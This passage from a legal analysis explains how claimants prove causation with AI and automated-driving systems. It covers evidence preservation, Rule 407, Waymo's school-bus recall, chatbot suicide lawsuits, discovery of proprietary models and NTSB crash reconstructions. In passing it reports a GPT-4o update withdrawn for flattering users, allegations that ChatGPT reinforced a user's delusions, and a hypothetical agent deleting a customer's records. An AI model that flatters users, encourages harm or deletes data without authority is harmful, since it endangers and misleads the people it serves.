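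The parties eventually agreed on narrower terms, which the court approved in *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, except for accounts linked to a list of websites. It still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, other than those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The agreement left the parties' duties under Rule 37(e) unchanged. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products.

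In July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to sanction OpenAI for the earlier deletion of conversation logs and for concealing that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", as AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the lawsuit was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November.

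### Updates and retired models

A car can download new driving software overnight. If a crashed car stays switched off and disconnected, it keeps the version that was running during the crash, even after other cars in the fleet are updated. The manufacturer should also save the development tools and simulator that match that version, since the car's files may not run without them.

Customers whose programs send requests to a model through an API have less control. The vendor can change the weights, the hidden instructions or the filters while keeping the model's name the same. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, since launching it a year earlier. It withdrew another update within days because the model had become too flattering. A customer who recorded only "GPT-4o" would not know which version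 had answered.

Some vendors offer dated versions with fixed weights, and a business that uses an agent for risky work should choose one and log its full name. The business can also run the same set of test prompts every day and save the results. A sudden change in the failure rate would suggest an unannounced update, but rounding and server load can change a single answer even when the model stays the same.

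When a vendor retires a model, customers can no longer test it. The vendor may still have the weights, so a claimant should specifically ask for preservation of the retired version. Tests on its successor may reveal little about the earlier model.

### When a jury can hear about a later fix

Even if both versions survive, the jury may not hear that the developer fixed the problem. If a measure taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the claimant from using it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning (Counsel Stack, *Federal Rules of Evidence*). *Understanding Evidence* gives two reasons for the rule: the law should not discourage people from making things safer, and a repair is weak evidence of earlier fault because careful people also make repairs.

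The court may admit the fix for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes the point, proving that a precaution was feasible. Suppose a vendor updates its agent after the agent deletes a customer's records. The customer cannot argue that the update proves the old version was defective. But if the vendor's expert testifies that no practical change could have prevented the deletion, the customer can ask to show the jury the update. To avoid this, a cautious vendor will concede that the change was feasible.

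A 1997 committee note, reproduced in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), explains that Rule 407 excludes only measures taken after the event that caused the harm. If a carmaker starts sending out a fix on Monday and an unrepaired car crashes on Wednesday, the rule doesn't exclude evidence of the fix.

It is less clear whether a routine model update counts as a remedial measure. The rule applies based on what the measure would have done, and its text doesn't mention motive. Read literally, it would cover a monthly update that happened to stop an agent from deleting records, even if the vendor had never heard of the deletion. The counterargument is that the vendor would have released the update anyway, so excluding the evidence doesn't encourage safety improvements. Courts have disagreed about similar changes by defendants who did not know of the injury.

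The policy argument for admitting evidence of routine updates is fairly strong, because a literal reading of the rule could exclude almost every change to a product that the developer revises every few weeks. But a new model differs from the old one in thousands of ways, so the disappearance of one bad behavior is poor evidence that the developer thought the old model defective. A defendant who invokes the rule also has to maintain, at least before the judge, that the update would have made the harm less likely, which is close to what the claimant wants to prove.

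Rule 407 does not list causation among the purposes it forbids. A claimant could therefore offer a comparison between versions solely to show what caused the harm, though the defendant will reply that the comparison is really being used to prove a defect. Claimants are in a better position if they can show causation with the old version alone, by changing one of its settings and running it again. Rule 407 limits only what the jury hears, so the claimant can still ask for both versions during discovery, when the parties exchange evidence.

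State evidence rules can differ. *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* makes a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect admissible to prove that defect. This may not help someone hit by a robotaxi whose maker also owns and operates it, because there is no purchaser to notify.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows what comparing behavior before and after an update can prove. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove around the front of it and past its extended stop arm while students were getting off. In October, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025) covering about 2,000 cars, which together drove some two million miles a week.

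Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 occasions that school year on which a Waymo illegally passed a stopped bus. The Austin school district said that five incidents occurred in November, after Waymo had released an update meant to solve the problem. In December Waymo recalled the vehicles, saying that a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then proceeding. The National Transportation Safety Board, which was investigating the Austin violations, learned of two more incidents that occurred in January 2026.

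The later violations are good evidence that the updates did not eliminate the behavior, but weaker evidence that the original fault remained, since the same behavior can have different causes. On January 14, a Waymo stopped for a bus and asked a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Counting that incident simply as another failure of the driving software would miss the human error.

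A count of violations also has to be compared with the number of opportunities to commit them. Suppose a fleet commits ten violations in the month before an update and two in the month after. If it met the same number of stopped buses in both months and the update had no effect, each of the 12 violations was equally likely to fall in either month. The chance of two or fewer falling in the second month would be (1 + 12 + 66) ÷ 2¹² ≈ 1.9%, so the update probably helped. But if a school holiday halved the number of buses in the second month, that chance rises to about 18%, and the evidence is much weaker.

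The way incidents are detected can also distort the count. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that most of the reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see the car. Koopman also asks whether the cars had been passing buses all along or had started in the fall of 2025. If they started then, a claimant should look for what changed in the software and how the change got through testing. If the behavior was older, the claimant should ask why Waymo had not found or fixed it. The most direct way to tell when it began would be to run earlier versions of the software on the same recorded encounters with buses, provided that Waymo kept them.

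Under Rule 407, how a family can use this history depends on the date of the injury. If a Waymo had hit a child in October 2025, the family could not have used the November update or the December recall to prove a defect, because both came after the injury. If the child had been hit in January 2026, after both, the rule would not bar the family from using them to show that Waymo knew about the danger.

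### Transcripts without the model

In lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, the chat logs are often still available even if the model is not. Both sides rely on them in the suit that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed against OpenAI in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports the parents' allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused the death. OpenAI said that the chatbot had told Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it.

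A complete transcript proves what the chatbot wrote without a replay, but it doesn't show how often the model would have given such an answer, or whether a safer design would have answered differently. To test this, an expert needs the model as it was on each date of the conversation, with its hidden instructions, its stored memories of the user and the scores from its safety filters. A conversation that lasted for months may have passed through several versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI may still have the weights, but claimants depend on it to have kept them.

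Even with the original model, an expert can test only part of the causal claim. The expert can show that another version would probably have given a safer reply, but cannot test how the person would have reacted to it. Jurors will have to decide from the rest of the evidence whether a different reply would have prevented the death.

Two deaths that follow the same chatbot conversations can also require separate proof of causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes his reasoning that whether the model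 caused the mother's death by encouraging harm to others was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm. Experts might need to test the same model for each tendency separately.

A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 state cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December 1 there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide, had earlier sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before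 any trial on causation.

### Promises to keep old weights

Some developers keep retired models for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. In November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to them and the models' possible welfare. xAI published the weights of an older Grok model in August 2025, and anyone who downloaded a copy can keep it whatever xAI does.

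These steps help, but a claimant should still ask for a court order or a written agreement that names the version. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary and gives litigants no right of access. It also concerns weights, while a chatbot's answer can change when the developer edits the hidden instructions or a filter without changing the weights. An expert who used the right weights with the wrong instructions would be testing a different system from the one the victim used.

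## Gaining access to proprietary models and code

A preserved model helps a claimant only if an expert can test it, but developers usually treat their models and code as trade secrets. In US federal courts, a claimant can use discovery to demand material relevant to the claim and proportional to the needs of the case. Trade secret status alone does not defeat the demand, so the judge usually has to decide how much the claimant needs to see and on what conditions.

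### What each level of access can prove

Claimants often start with only the system's outputs, such as a saved chat, but a collection of bad outputs is weak evidence of how often the system fails. The New York Times attached examples of ChatGPT copying its articles to its complaint against OpenAI. In March 2026 OpenAI asked for the prompts and outputs behind one exhibit, and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Such records matter because a result that took 10,000 attempts suggests a rarer failure than one that appeared on the first. Anyone collecting outputs for a lawsuit should therefore save the unsuccessful attempts too.

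A test interface lets the expert choose the inputs and repeat them. The expert can then measure a failure rate, or change one part of the input and see whether the outcome changes. But the interface has to run the version that produced the disputed output. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it added a filter against copying protected text. Tests of the filtered ChatGPT could not show how often the unfiltered version had copied articles. An interface built for a lawsuit should let the expert switch such filters on and off, so that the expert can also test whether a missing filter was a but-for cause.

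Activity logs tie the evidence to the particular event, and internal documents can show what the developer knew and which safer designs it had considered. A claimant needs this material to prove negligence or a design defect, because test runs alone cannot prove either. Logs and documents cannot show what the system would have done under different conditions unless the developer tested those conditions.

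Source code is most useful for examining the ordinary software around a model. It can show, for example, whether an agent could delete records without a person's approval. It explains much less about the model's outputs, which depend on the weights.

With the weights, code and configuration record, an expert can replay the event without the developer's help and alter the model. The expert can also record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, and change some of them to see which affected the output. This access still doesn't show which training data or engineering decision produced the weights. Having the weights of a related model isn't enough either. In their case against Microsoft, the News Plaintiffs (2025) asked to inspect Deucalion, a model that Microsoft had trained further and deployed in its Copilot chatbot.

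Cen, Ismael and Zheng argue in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that different kinds of access can often substitute for one another. The company whose agent deleted its order records needs to compare the old and new versions on the same task. An interface to both would be enough, so the vendor could keep the weights on its own servers. Claimants will generally do better by asking for the least sensitive access that lets them answer their question.

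### Showing need before seeing the evidence

Claimants face what Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22". They cannot justify a request for access without evidence that only the developer has, and the developer doesn't have to provide that evidence until claimants justify the request. Developers argue that published descriptions are enough, that existing studies already show the system works, or that the system didn't make the decision. They also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets, invade users' privacy or cost too much.

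The argument that the system didn't make the decision is a claim about causation, and a court may accept it before the claimant can test it. *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024) concerned a visa decision made with Chinook, software that displays applicants' information to immigration officers. The government described Chinook as an organizational tool, and the court did not grant access to the officers' working notes or to a risk indicator. According to Cen and colleagues, the applicant therefore could not investigate whether the way Chinook presented the evidence had constrained the officer's reasoning.

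Patients suing UnitedHealth over denials of care avoided a similar defense, that the insurer's nH Predict algorithm only guided physicians. UnitedHealth's policies had promised that physicians would make the decisions, so the patients could claim that relying on the algorithm was itself a breach of contract. Injury claimants will seldom have such a promise.

Cen and colleagues identify seven things that developers have and claimants usually lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure (the tools for running and analyzing models). Lawyers tend to overlook the last three. A two-terabyte model would fill the memory of 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, so a claimant who won a copy of the weights might be unable to run the model. Without expertise, a claimant may not even know what to request.

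### Why Chubbs and Pickett came out differently

Two criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, show how much depends on the expert's explanation. TrueAllele analyzes samples containing DNA from several people. It calculates how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed than if an unrelated person did. Cybergenetics publishes its method but keeps its roughly 170,000 lines of source code secret.

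Martell Chubbs was charged with a murder committed in 1977. One laboratory estimated that about one in 10,000 African Americans would share the DNA profile it had found. The software TrueAllele reported a match 1.62 quintillion times more probable than coincidence. Chubbs asked for the code, but the California Court of Appeal refused his request in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015). The court applied a test from a civil case, *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), which requires a "particularized showing" that the trade secret is relevant and necessary. Chubbs's expert had said that reading the code was the only satisfactory way to check the result, but had not explained how it would help. The court also thought the defense's claim to need the code was weaker because the defense already had manuals, patents and articles.

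The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) also required a particularized need, but found that Pickett had shown one. His expert, Nathaniel Adams, submitted a 24-page declaration that listed the materials he wanted and explained the tests he would run with them. Adams had already reviewed the code of two similar programs, STRmix and New York City's FST. Reviewers of FST's code had found that it silently dropped some DNA data, which tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. FST's published method did not reveal this.

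The courts also disagreed about what the existing studies proved. The California court accepted that scientists could validate a program without its code. The New Jersey court noted that TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and that none checked whether the code carried out the method correctly. The New Jersey court was in the minority, since 18 courts had already rejected independent review of the code.

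Part of the evidence in *Pickett* was weaker than it looked. STRmix (2021) complained that briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software, and the court acknowledged that testing, not code review, had first uncovered STRmix's errors. FST is a better example of code review finding errors. Chubbs's own data also give some support for closer scrutiny. Cybergenetics (2022) lists results that range from about ten thousand to more than a quintillion, depending on the software. Two versions of one program, LikeLTD, gave results that differed by a factor of more than 1,600. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, so none of these results was tested at trial.

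Civil claimants can't rely on everything in *Pickett*, because the decision rested partly on a criminal defendant's right to a fair trial. The court also stressed that there is no true value to check TrueAllele's answer against. A developer could argue that, by contrast, anyone can see whether a car hit a cyclist or an agent deleted a file, so outside testing is enough. This is often right, but it doesn't justify refusing all access, because the claimant still needs an interface to run the tests. To meet the California test, the claimant's expert should describe a specific experiment, say which version and inputs it requires, and explain what each possible result would prove.

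### A proposed test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test that would apply even before discovery begins. To try it on the deleted order records, suppose the company has a log of the deletion and asks for the weights of both versions of the agent.

The court first asks whether the company lacks the evidence to prove its claim but could prove it with everything the vendor has. If so, the test continues. Here the company can't tell from the log alone whether the new version made deletion more likely, but the vendor could find out by running both versions.

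The court then divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk. The benefit is what the company would have to spend to obtain equivalent access on its own, and the risk is the vendor's expected loss from granting it. The ratio must be at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to "reproduce the cause of action". For example, if training equivalents of both versions would cost $100 million, and handing over the weights carries a 1% chance of a leak costing the vendor $2 billion, the expected loss is $20 million and the ratio for the weights is 100 ÷ 20 = 5. The minimum access is a test interface on the vendor's servers, which saves the company the same $100 million. If the expected loss from the interface is only $100,000, its ratio is 1,000. The court would refuse access to the weights but would grant the interface if the company asked for it.

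The vendor can propose an alternative, such as running the tests itself, if this would serve the company's purpose equally well and not lower the ratio. It could also keep everything secret and let the jury draw an adverse inference.

The result is sensible, but the calculation behind it is unreliable. The company couldn't really buy equivalent access at any price, because a newly trained model would have different weights and might not delete records at the same rate. The vendor also knows far more than the court about what a leak would cost. If the vendor had erased the old version, even the vendor's own access might not be enough to prove the claim, so the test would stop at its opening questions and the company would have to seek penalties for the lost evidence. Those questions and the search for safer alternatives are useful without the calculation. The EU's revised product liability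 directive deals with the circular problem more simply, by letting courts order disclosure once a claim is plausible.

### The New York Times inspection machines

When evidence is too large to hand over, a party can give the other side supervised access to it, as OpenAI did with its training data. The Times and other newspapers wanted to know which of their articles OpenAI had used. OpenAI put hundreds of terabytes of text on a storage system and gave the newspapers' experts virtual machines (computers simulated in software) to search it. The experts could ask OpenAI to install their own programs, but OpenAI controlled the environment they worked in.

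The News Plaintiffs and OpenAI described the first weeks very differently in a joint letter to the judge in November 2024. The plaintiffs complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said they had spent 27 person-days on the search. OpenAI blamed badly written searches that had overloaded the file system, and said the disruptions stopped once the experts managed their use of the system better. It had also offered to run some searches itself. The plaintiffs wanted OpenAI to admit which articles it had used. OpenAI replied that their formal requests covered nearly 20 million works and required almost 500 million separate answers.

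On November 14, OpenAI engineers erased all the newspapers' programs and search results on one of the two machines, according to a letter quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The newspapers' lawyers called the erasure accidental (Karpan, 2024, *NYT To OpenAI*), while OpenAI attributed it to improper handling of the machines. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without the folder structure and file names, so the experts could not use it to trace where the articles had gone.

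The experts had to reconstruct work that existed only on their opponent's computer, although the training data was not lost. An inspection agreement should let the claimant's experts copy their programs and results to another computer every day, after someone has checked them for secrets. It should also forbid the opponent from changing the inspection computer without notice. An injury claimant would need the same protection while testing a model, since thousands of test runs are just as easy to erase.

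OpenAI later agreed to do more of the searching. Cen and colleagues describe a method that looks for the newspapers' web addresses and for matching six-word sequences. This spares the newspapers much of the work, but it can miss an article that someone paraphrased and republished on another site. In their July 2026 sanctions motion, the publishers said that OpenAI had hidden its ability to search the data for two years, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). They said this ability emerged only when a company witness testified a second time. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI called the allegations false. Claimants should still ask for sworn testimony about a developer's search and testing tools before they agree to build their own.

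### When developers have good reasons to resist

Developers have the strongest grounds for refusing access when a claimant wants a copy of the model's weights. If a copy were stolen, the thief could run the model without its safety filters, and no court order could recall the copies. The risk of theft is a much weaker reason to refuse tests on the developer's own servers, because the weights can stay there.

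Users' privacy is a serious concern because those whose conversations become evidence usually have nothing to do with the lawsuit. When the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI (2025) objected that these users had no opportunity to oppose the disclosure. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* reports that Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026, finding that the safeguards, including the removal of identifying details, were adequate. The plaintiffs then complained that billions of redactions had removed the names of news outlets and reporters, which made the logs harder to search. In an injury case, redactions should leave the model version, the times and the order of the messages intact.

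A smaller sample also protects privacy, but rarer failures require larger samples. If a failure occurs in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 10,000 conversations can estimate its rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. If it occurs once in a million conversations, even a sample of 20 million would contain only about 20 failures.

Courts can manage costs by ordering a small sample first and splitting the expense between the parties. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment discrimination case, the court ordered a sample of backup tapes restored before deciding whether to restore the rest, then made the employee pay part of the cost. A court could likewise order a few hundred test runs of a model and approve thousands more only if the first runs suggest a meaningful difference.

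### Protective orders, neutral experts and agreed tests

A protective order lets the other side's experts see a secret but limits who may see it and what they may do with it. In *Pickett*, Cybergenetics first offered to show its code on a computer in a room under video surveillance. The expert could take only handwritten notes and would automatically owe $1 million for a breach. Perlin himself estimated that reading the code at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years, and Adams also needed to run the program.

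The New Jersey Appellate Division left the terms of the protective order to the trial judge but pointed to a model order from the federal court in Northern California, which lets experts print parts of the code and imposes no automatic fine. Pickett's proposal barred anyone with an interest in competing software and provided for civil and criminal sanctions for willful breaches. For a machine learning system, the order should also let the expert run scripts, record activations if the claim requires them, and take away the results.

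Finding an expert the developer will accept may be difficult because many AI specialists have worked for a developer or hope to. In criminal cases, California's rules let the judge examine an expert's employment history and reject one with competing economic interests, unless no other expert is available.

Using a neutral expert reduces the number of people who see the proprietary model or code. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint one, whom both sides can question. New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a similar outside review in *State v. Chun* (2008), when it made a breathalyzer manufacturer disclose its code. The review found significant errors. But a neutral expert may overlook a problem that the claimant's own expert would have pursued, so the claimant should be able to propose tests and see the raw results.

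The least intrusive arrangement is for the developer to run the tests. In *Chubbs*, Cybergenetics offered to run TrueAllele on a limited set of data chosen by the defense. Such an offer can be enough when the dispute is about how a system behaves, provided that the developer can't choose the conditions or discard unwelcome results. Before the first run, the parties should agree in writing on:

- the model version, its hash, and all the instructions, filters and settings around it
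- the inputs, the number of runs and what counts as a failure
- who will watch the tests, and how the claimant will get a complete copy of the outputs

The claimant can also include inputs whose original answers appear in the activity log from the event. If the tested model gives those answers far less often than expected under its recorded settings, the developer may be running the wrong version.

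## Reconstructing a crash from incomplete records, as the NTSB does

Before an expert can design a test of a driving system, someone has to establish what the car did and what was around it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, does this for the crashes it investigates. It also determines their probable cause and makes nonbinding safety recommendations. Its investigators usually have several incomplete records of a crash and look for an explanation that fits them all.

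*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (NTSB, 2026), dated March 31, covers two nighttime crashes of 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Both cars were using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. In San Antonio on February 24, 2024, one Ford hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the center lane of an interstate, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, the other Ford hit a Hyundai Elantra that had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius, killing the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or swerved before impact.

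### The surviving records

Three devices in each Ford could hold relevant data. The event data recorder, part of the airbag control module, stored five seconds of speed, braking and steering. The driver monitoring module tracked the driver's gaze with a camera on the steering column. The BlueCruise module stored what the forward camera and radar had detected. Ford also received data wirelessly through two telematics programs, one that sampled driving data every second on approved highways and one that sent a short message whenever the driver monitoring changed state.

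| Record | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Last 5 seconds; 74.7 mph at impact | Last 5 seconds; 72.4 mph at impact |
| Driver monitoring module | Gaze for the last 5 seconds, one photograph | Gaze for the last 5 seconds, one photograph |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing | Last 2 seconds of detections, six small images |
| Driving telematics | Ended 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | Nothing from the trip |
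| Driver monitoring telematics | Ended 6 seconds before impact | Ended 23 seconds before impact |
| Struck vehicles | Honda too old for a data download | Elantra's recorder worked; Prius's recorded nothing |

The event data recorders recorded separately whether automatic emergency braking was switched on and whether the car had requested it. In both crashes, the system was on but the car had not requested emergency braking. Ford lets drivers switch the system off, so a record showing only that the car did not brake would not have ruled out that the driver had disabled it.

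Investigators needed Ford's help to read much of the rest. Ford decrypted the data from the driver monitoring and BlueCruise modules, in one case with a special tool from the monitoring system's supplier. Without that help, the NTSB says, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Ford was also a party to both investigations, but NTSB rules bar anyone who represents claimants or insurers from being one. A victim's family may therefore begin a lawsuit knowing much less about the data than the manufacturer.

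### San Antonio, where the automation module recorded nothing

Data from the driver monitoring module were the best evidence of why the San Antonio driver did not react. In the last five seconds he looked at the center screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He had told police he was following directions to a charging station, and the screen would have displayed those directions.

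Telematics data extended this record further back. The car had warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Each warning followed either five or eight seconds of looking away, but the data did not show which. Adding the four seconds he looked away in the final stretch, the NTSB calculated that his eyes had been off the road for between 14 (4 + 2 × 5) and 20 (4 + 2 × 8) of the last 30 seconds. The monitoring system still rated him attentive throughout the last five seconds, because even a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted its timer.

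His distraction would have mattered less if another car had hidden the Honda until the last moment, a situation engineers call a cut-out. A driver ahead of the Ford had swerved around the Honda and then seen the crash in her mirror. Her estimates of the time in between ranged from five to 15 seconds. The road was straight for 1,200 feet past the crash site, so at 70 mph she could have kept the site in view for nearly 12 seconds. The NTSB concluded that she had not been directly in front of the Ford and that this was not a cut-out.

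Her shortest estimate, five seconds, is enough to support the conclusion. The Ford traveled about 550 feet in that time. A driver who took two seconds to react and then braked at 1 g, a rate the NTSB considers typical of similar cars on a dry, level road, would have needed a little over 400 feet to stop. On those figures, the driver's inattention was a but-for cause of the crash.

Physical evidence helped establish how visible the Honda had been. Neither the witness nor the Ford driver remembered seeing lights on it. But in the laboratory, investigators found a stretched filament in one of its rear bulbs, which happens when a crash jolts a filament that is hot and lit. The bulb served as both brake light and parking light, and the investigators could not tell which light had been on.

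Investigators could not establish why the car had failed to brake. The missing BlueCruise data would have shown whether the camera and radar detected the Honda, the system's confidence level, and whether it classified the Honda as moving or stationary. Ford suggested that the module had lost power in the crash, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterward, so the car still had some power. The NTSB did not determine why the data were missing.

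These gaps affect some legal claims more than others. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, so that it would not brake for signs and bridges. A claimant can criticize that choice without the module's data. But to prove causation, the claimant would also have to show that the sensors would have picked out this Honda early enough for a different design to help, and the best evidence of that is missing.

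Investigators also could not determine why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication, and he had heart disease. The fuel tank was cracked, probably by the collision, so nobody could tell whether the car had run out of fuel. The NTSB said only that the driver's impairment "could have contributed."

### Philadelphia, where it recorded two seconds

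In Philadelphia the BlueCruise module recorded what the sensors reported, five times a second:

- At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, they reported a moving vehicle about 233 feet ahead and 15 feet or so to the right.
- From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds, they reported no vehicle.
- At 0.4 seconds, they reported a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead.
- In the last 0.2 seconds, the system requested a collision warning.

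Two seconds before impact, the Ford was about 209 feet from the Elantra, so the moving vehicle was slightly beyond the Elantra and one lane over. The NTSB concluded that it was probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The tire marks it left matched this path.

Emergency braking required the highest confidence level, 5, from the combined camera and radar data, but the level stayed at 0. The camera reported no threat, so the NTSB thought radar alone had probably detected the Elantra at 0.4 seconds. That may not have been enough to trigger braking, since radar often produces false detections of stationary objects.

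A lower confidence threshold would have made little difference by then. Under the braking assumptions the NTSB uses elsewhere in the report (1 g, reached after 0.2 seconds), an immediate stop command at 49 feet would have reduced the impact speed by less than 10 mph. A claimant would do better to ask why the system did not report the Elantra a second or two earlier.

The two-second recording was too short to show when the Genesis had left the Ford's lane. At 71 mph, the Ford driver could have seen the Elantra for about five seconds if nothing blocked her view, but for little more than two if the Genesis had moved over just before the recording began. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers took 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. An attentive driver at her speed might therefore have had time to do little more than touch the brakes. The NTSB's view that an attentive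 driver would probably have had time to react assumes that the driver was travelling at the posted work zone limit of 45 mph. In a lawsuit, her speed would therefore be easier to prove as a but-for cause than her distraction.

The Elantra's recorder showed that the car had been stationary with its engine idling. Its front airbag deployed 160 milliseconds after the Ford hit it from behind. Rear impacts do not normally set off front airbags, so investigators inferred that the Ford had by then pushed it into the Prius. The Prius's recorder, which works only when the ignition is on, held nothing from the crash. The car was therefore probably off, which fits the police account of a breakdown. Investigators could draw on this missing record because they knew what would stop the device from recording, but they had no such explanation for the BlueCruise module in San Antonio.

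Some of the NTSB's other inferences depend on assumptions that an opposing expert could test. One example is the driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash. A hospital measured 0.126 g/dL in her serum about three and a half hours later. Dividing by 1.2 converts this to a blood level of 0.105. People eliminate between 0.01 and 0.025 g/dL an hour, so her level at the time of the crash was between 0.105 + 3.5 × 0.01 = 0.14 and 0.105 + 3.5 × 0.025 = 0.19. Pennsylvania's standard for presuming impairment is 0.08, so she was above it at either elimination rate.

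The NTSB's inference that Ford's speed limiter was off is less secure. The limiter, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, keeps the car within a chosen margin of the speed limit, up to 20 mph over, but none of Ford's records show whether it was on or what limit it had detected. The NTSB based its inference on the car's speed of 71 or 72 mph, because the limiter would have allowed at most 65 in a 45 mph zone. But the car's map still gave the old limit of 55, which would have allowed 75. The inference therefore depends on the camera having read the 45 mph signs, which a record of the detected limit would have shown. The NTSB thought the camera should have read them, since they were clearly visible and the camera takes precedence over the map.

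### Testing an identical car

The driver monitoring data from Philadelphia indicated that the driver was looking through the windshield for the full five seconds. But the photograph from two seconds before impact showed her forearms on the steering wheel and a dark, rectangular object in her left hand. Investigators suspected that she had been looking at a phone held above the wheel, and that the system had mistaken this for watching the road.

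Investigators tested the idea in November 2024 at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, using an undamaged car of the same model. Ford set up the monitoring system to run while the car was parked and to display its output live. The investigators adjusted the steering column and positioned a volunteer until the camera's view matched the photograph. The volunteer then looked at a series of markers, and at a phone held upright and sideways.

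Whenever the volunteer looked at the phone, the system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield." When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone there, it classified his gaze as "Instruments." It also correctly classified most of his looks just below the windshield, so it was not giving the same answer everywhere. The test was limited because the volunteer was three inches taller than the driver and may not have sat in quite the same position.

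The test proves that the system could make this mistake, which is general causation. The NTSB accordingly found that the system "would have permitted" the driver to use her phone without an alert. The evidence that she did so is the photograph and her failure to react. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but they would not show use of other apps, and investigators never obtained data from the phone itself.

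### Tempe and Mountain View

Investigators had far better records of the first pedestrian death involving an automated test car. On March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber vehicle with a safety driver and an automated driving system still in development struck a woman walking a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the system's capabilities, the supervision of the safety driver and Uber's safety culture among the issues the agency examined.

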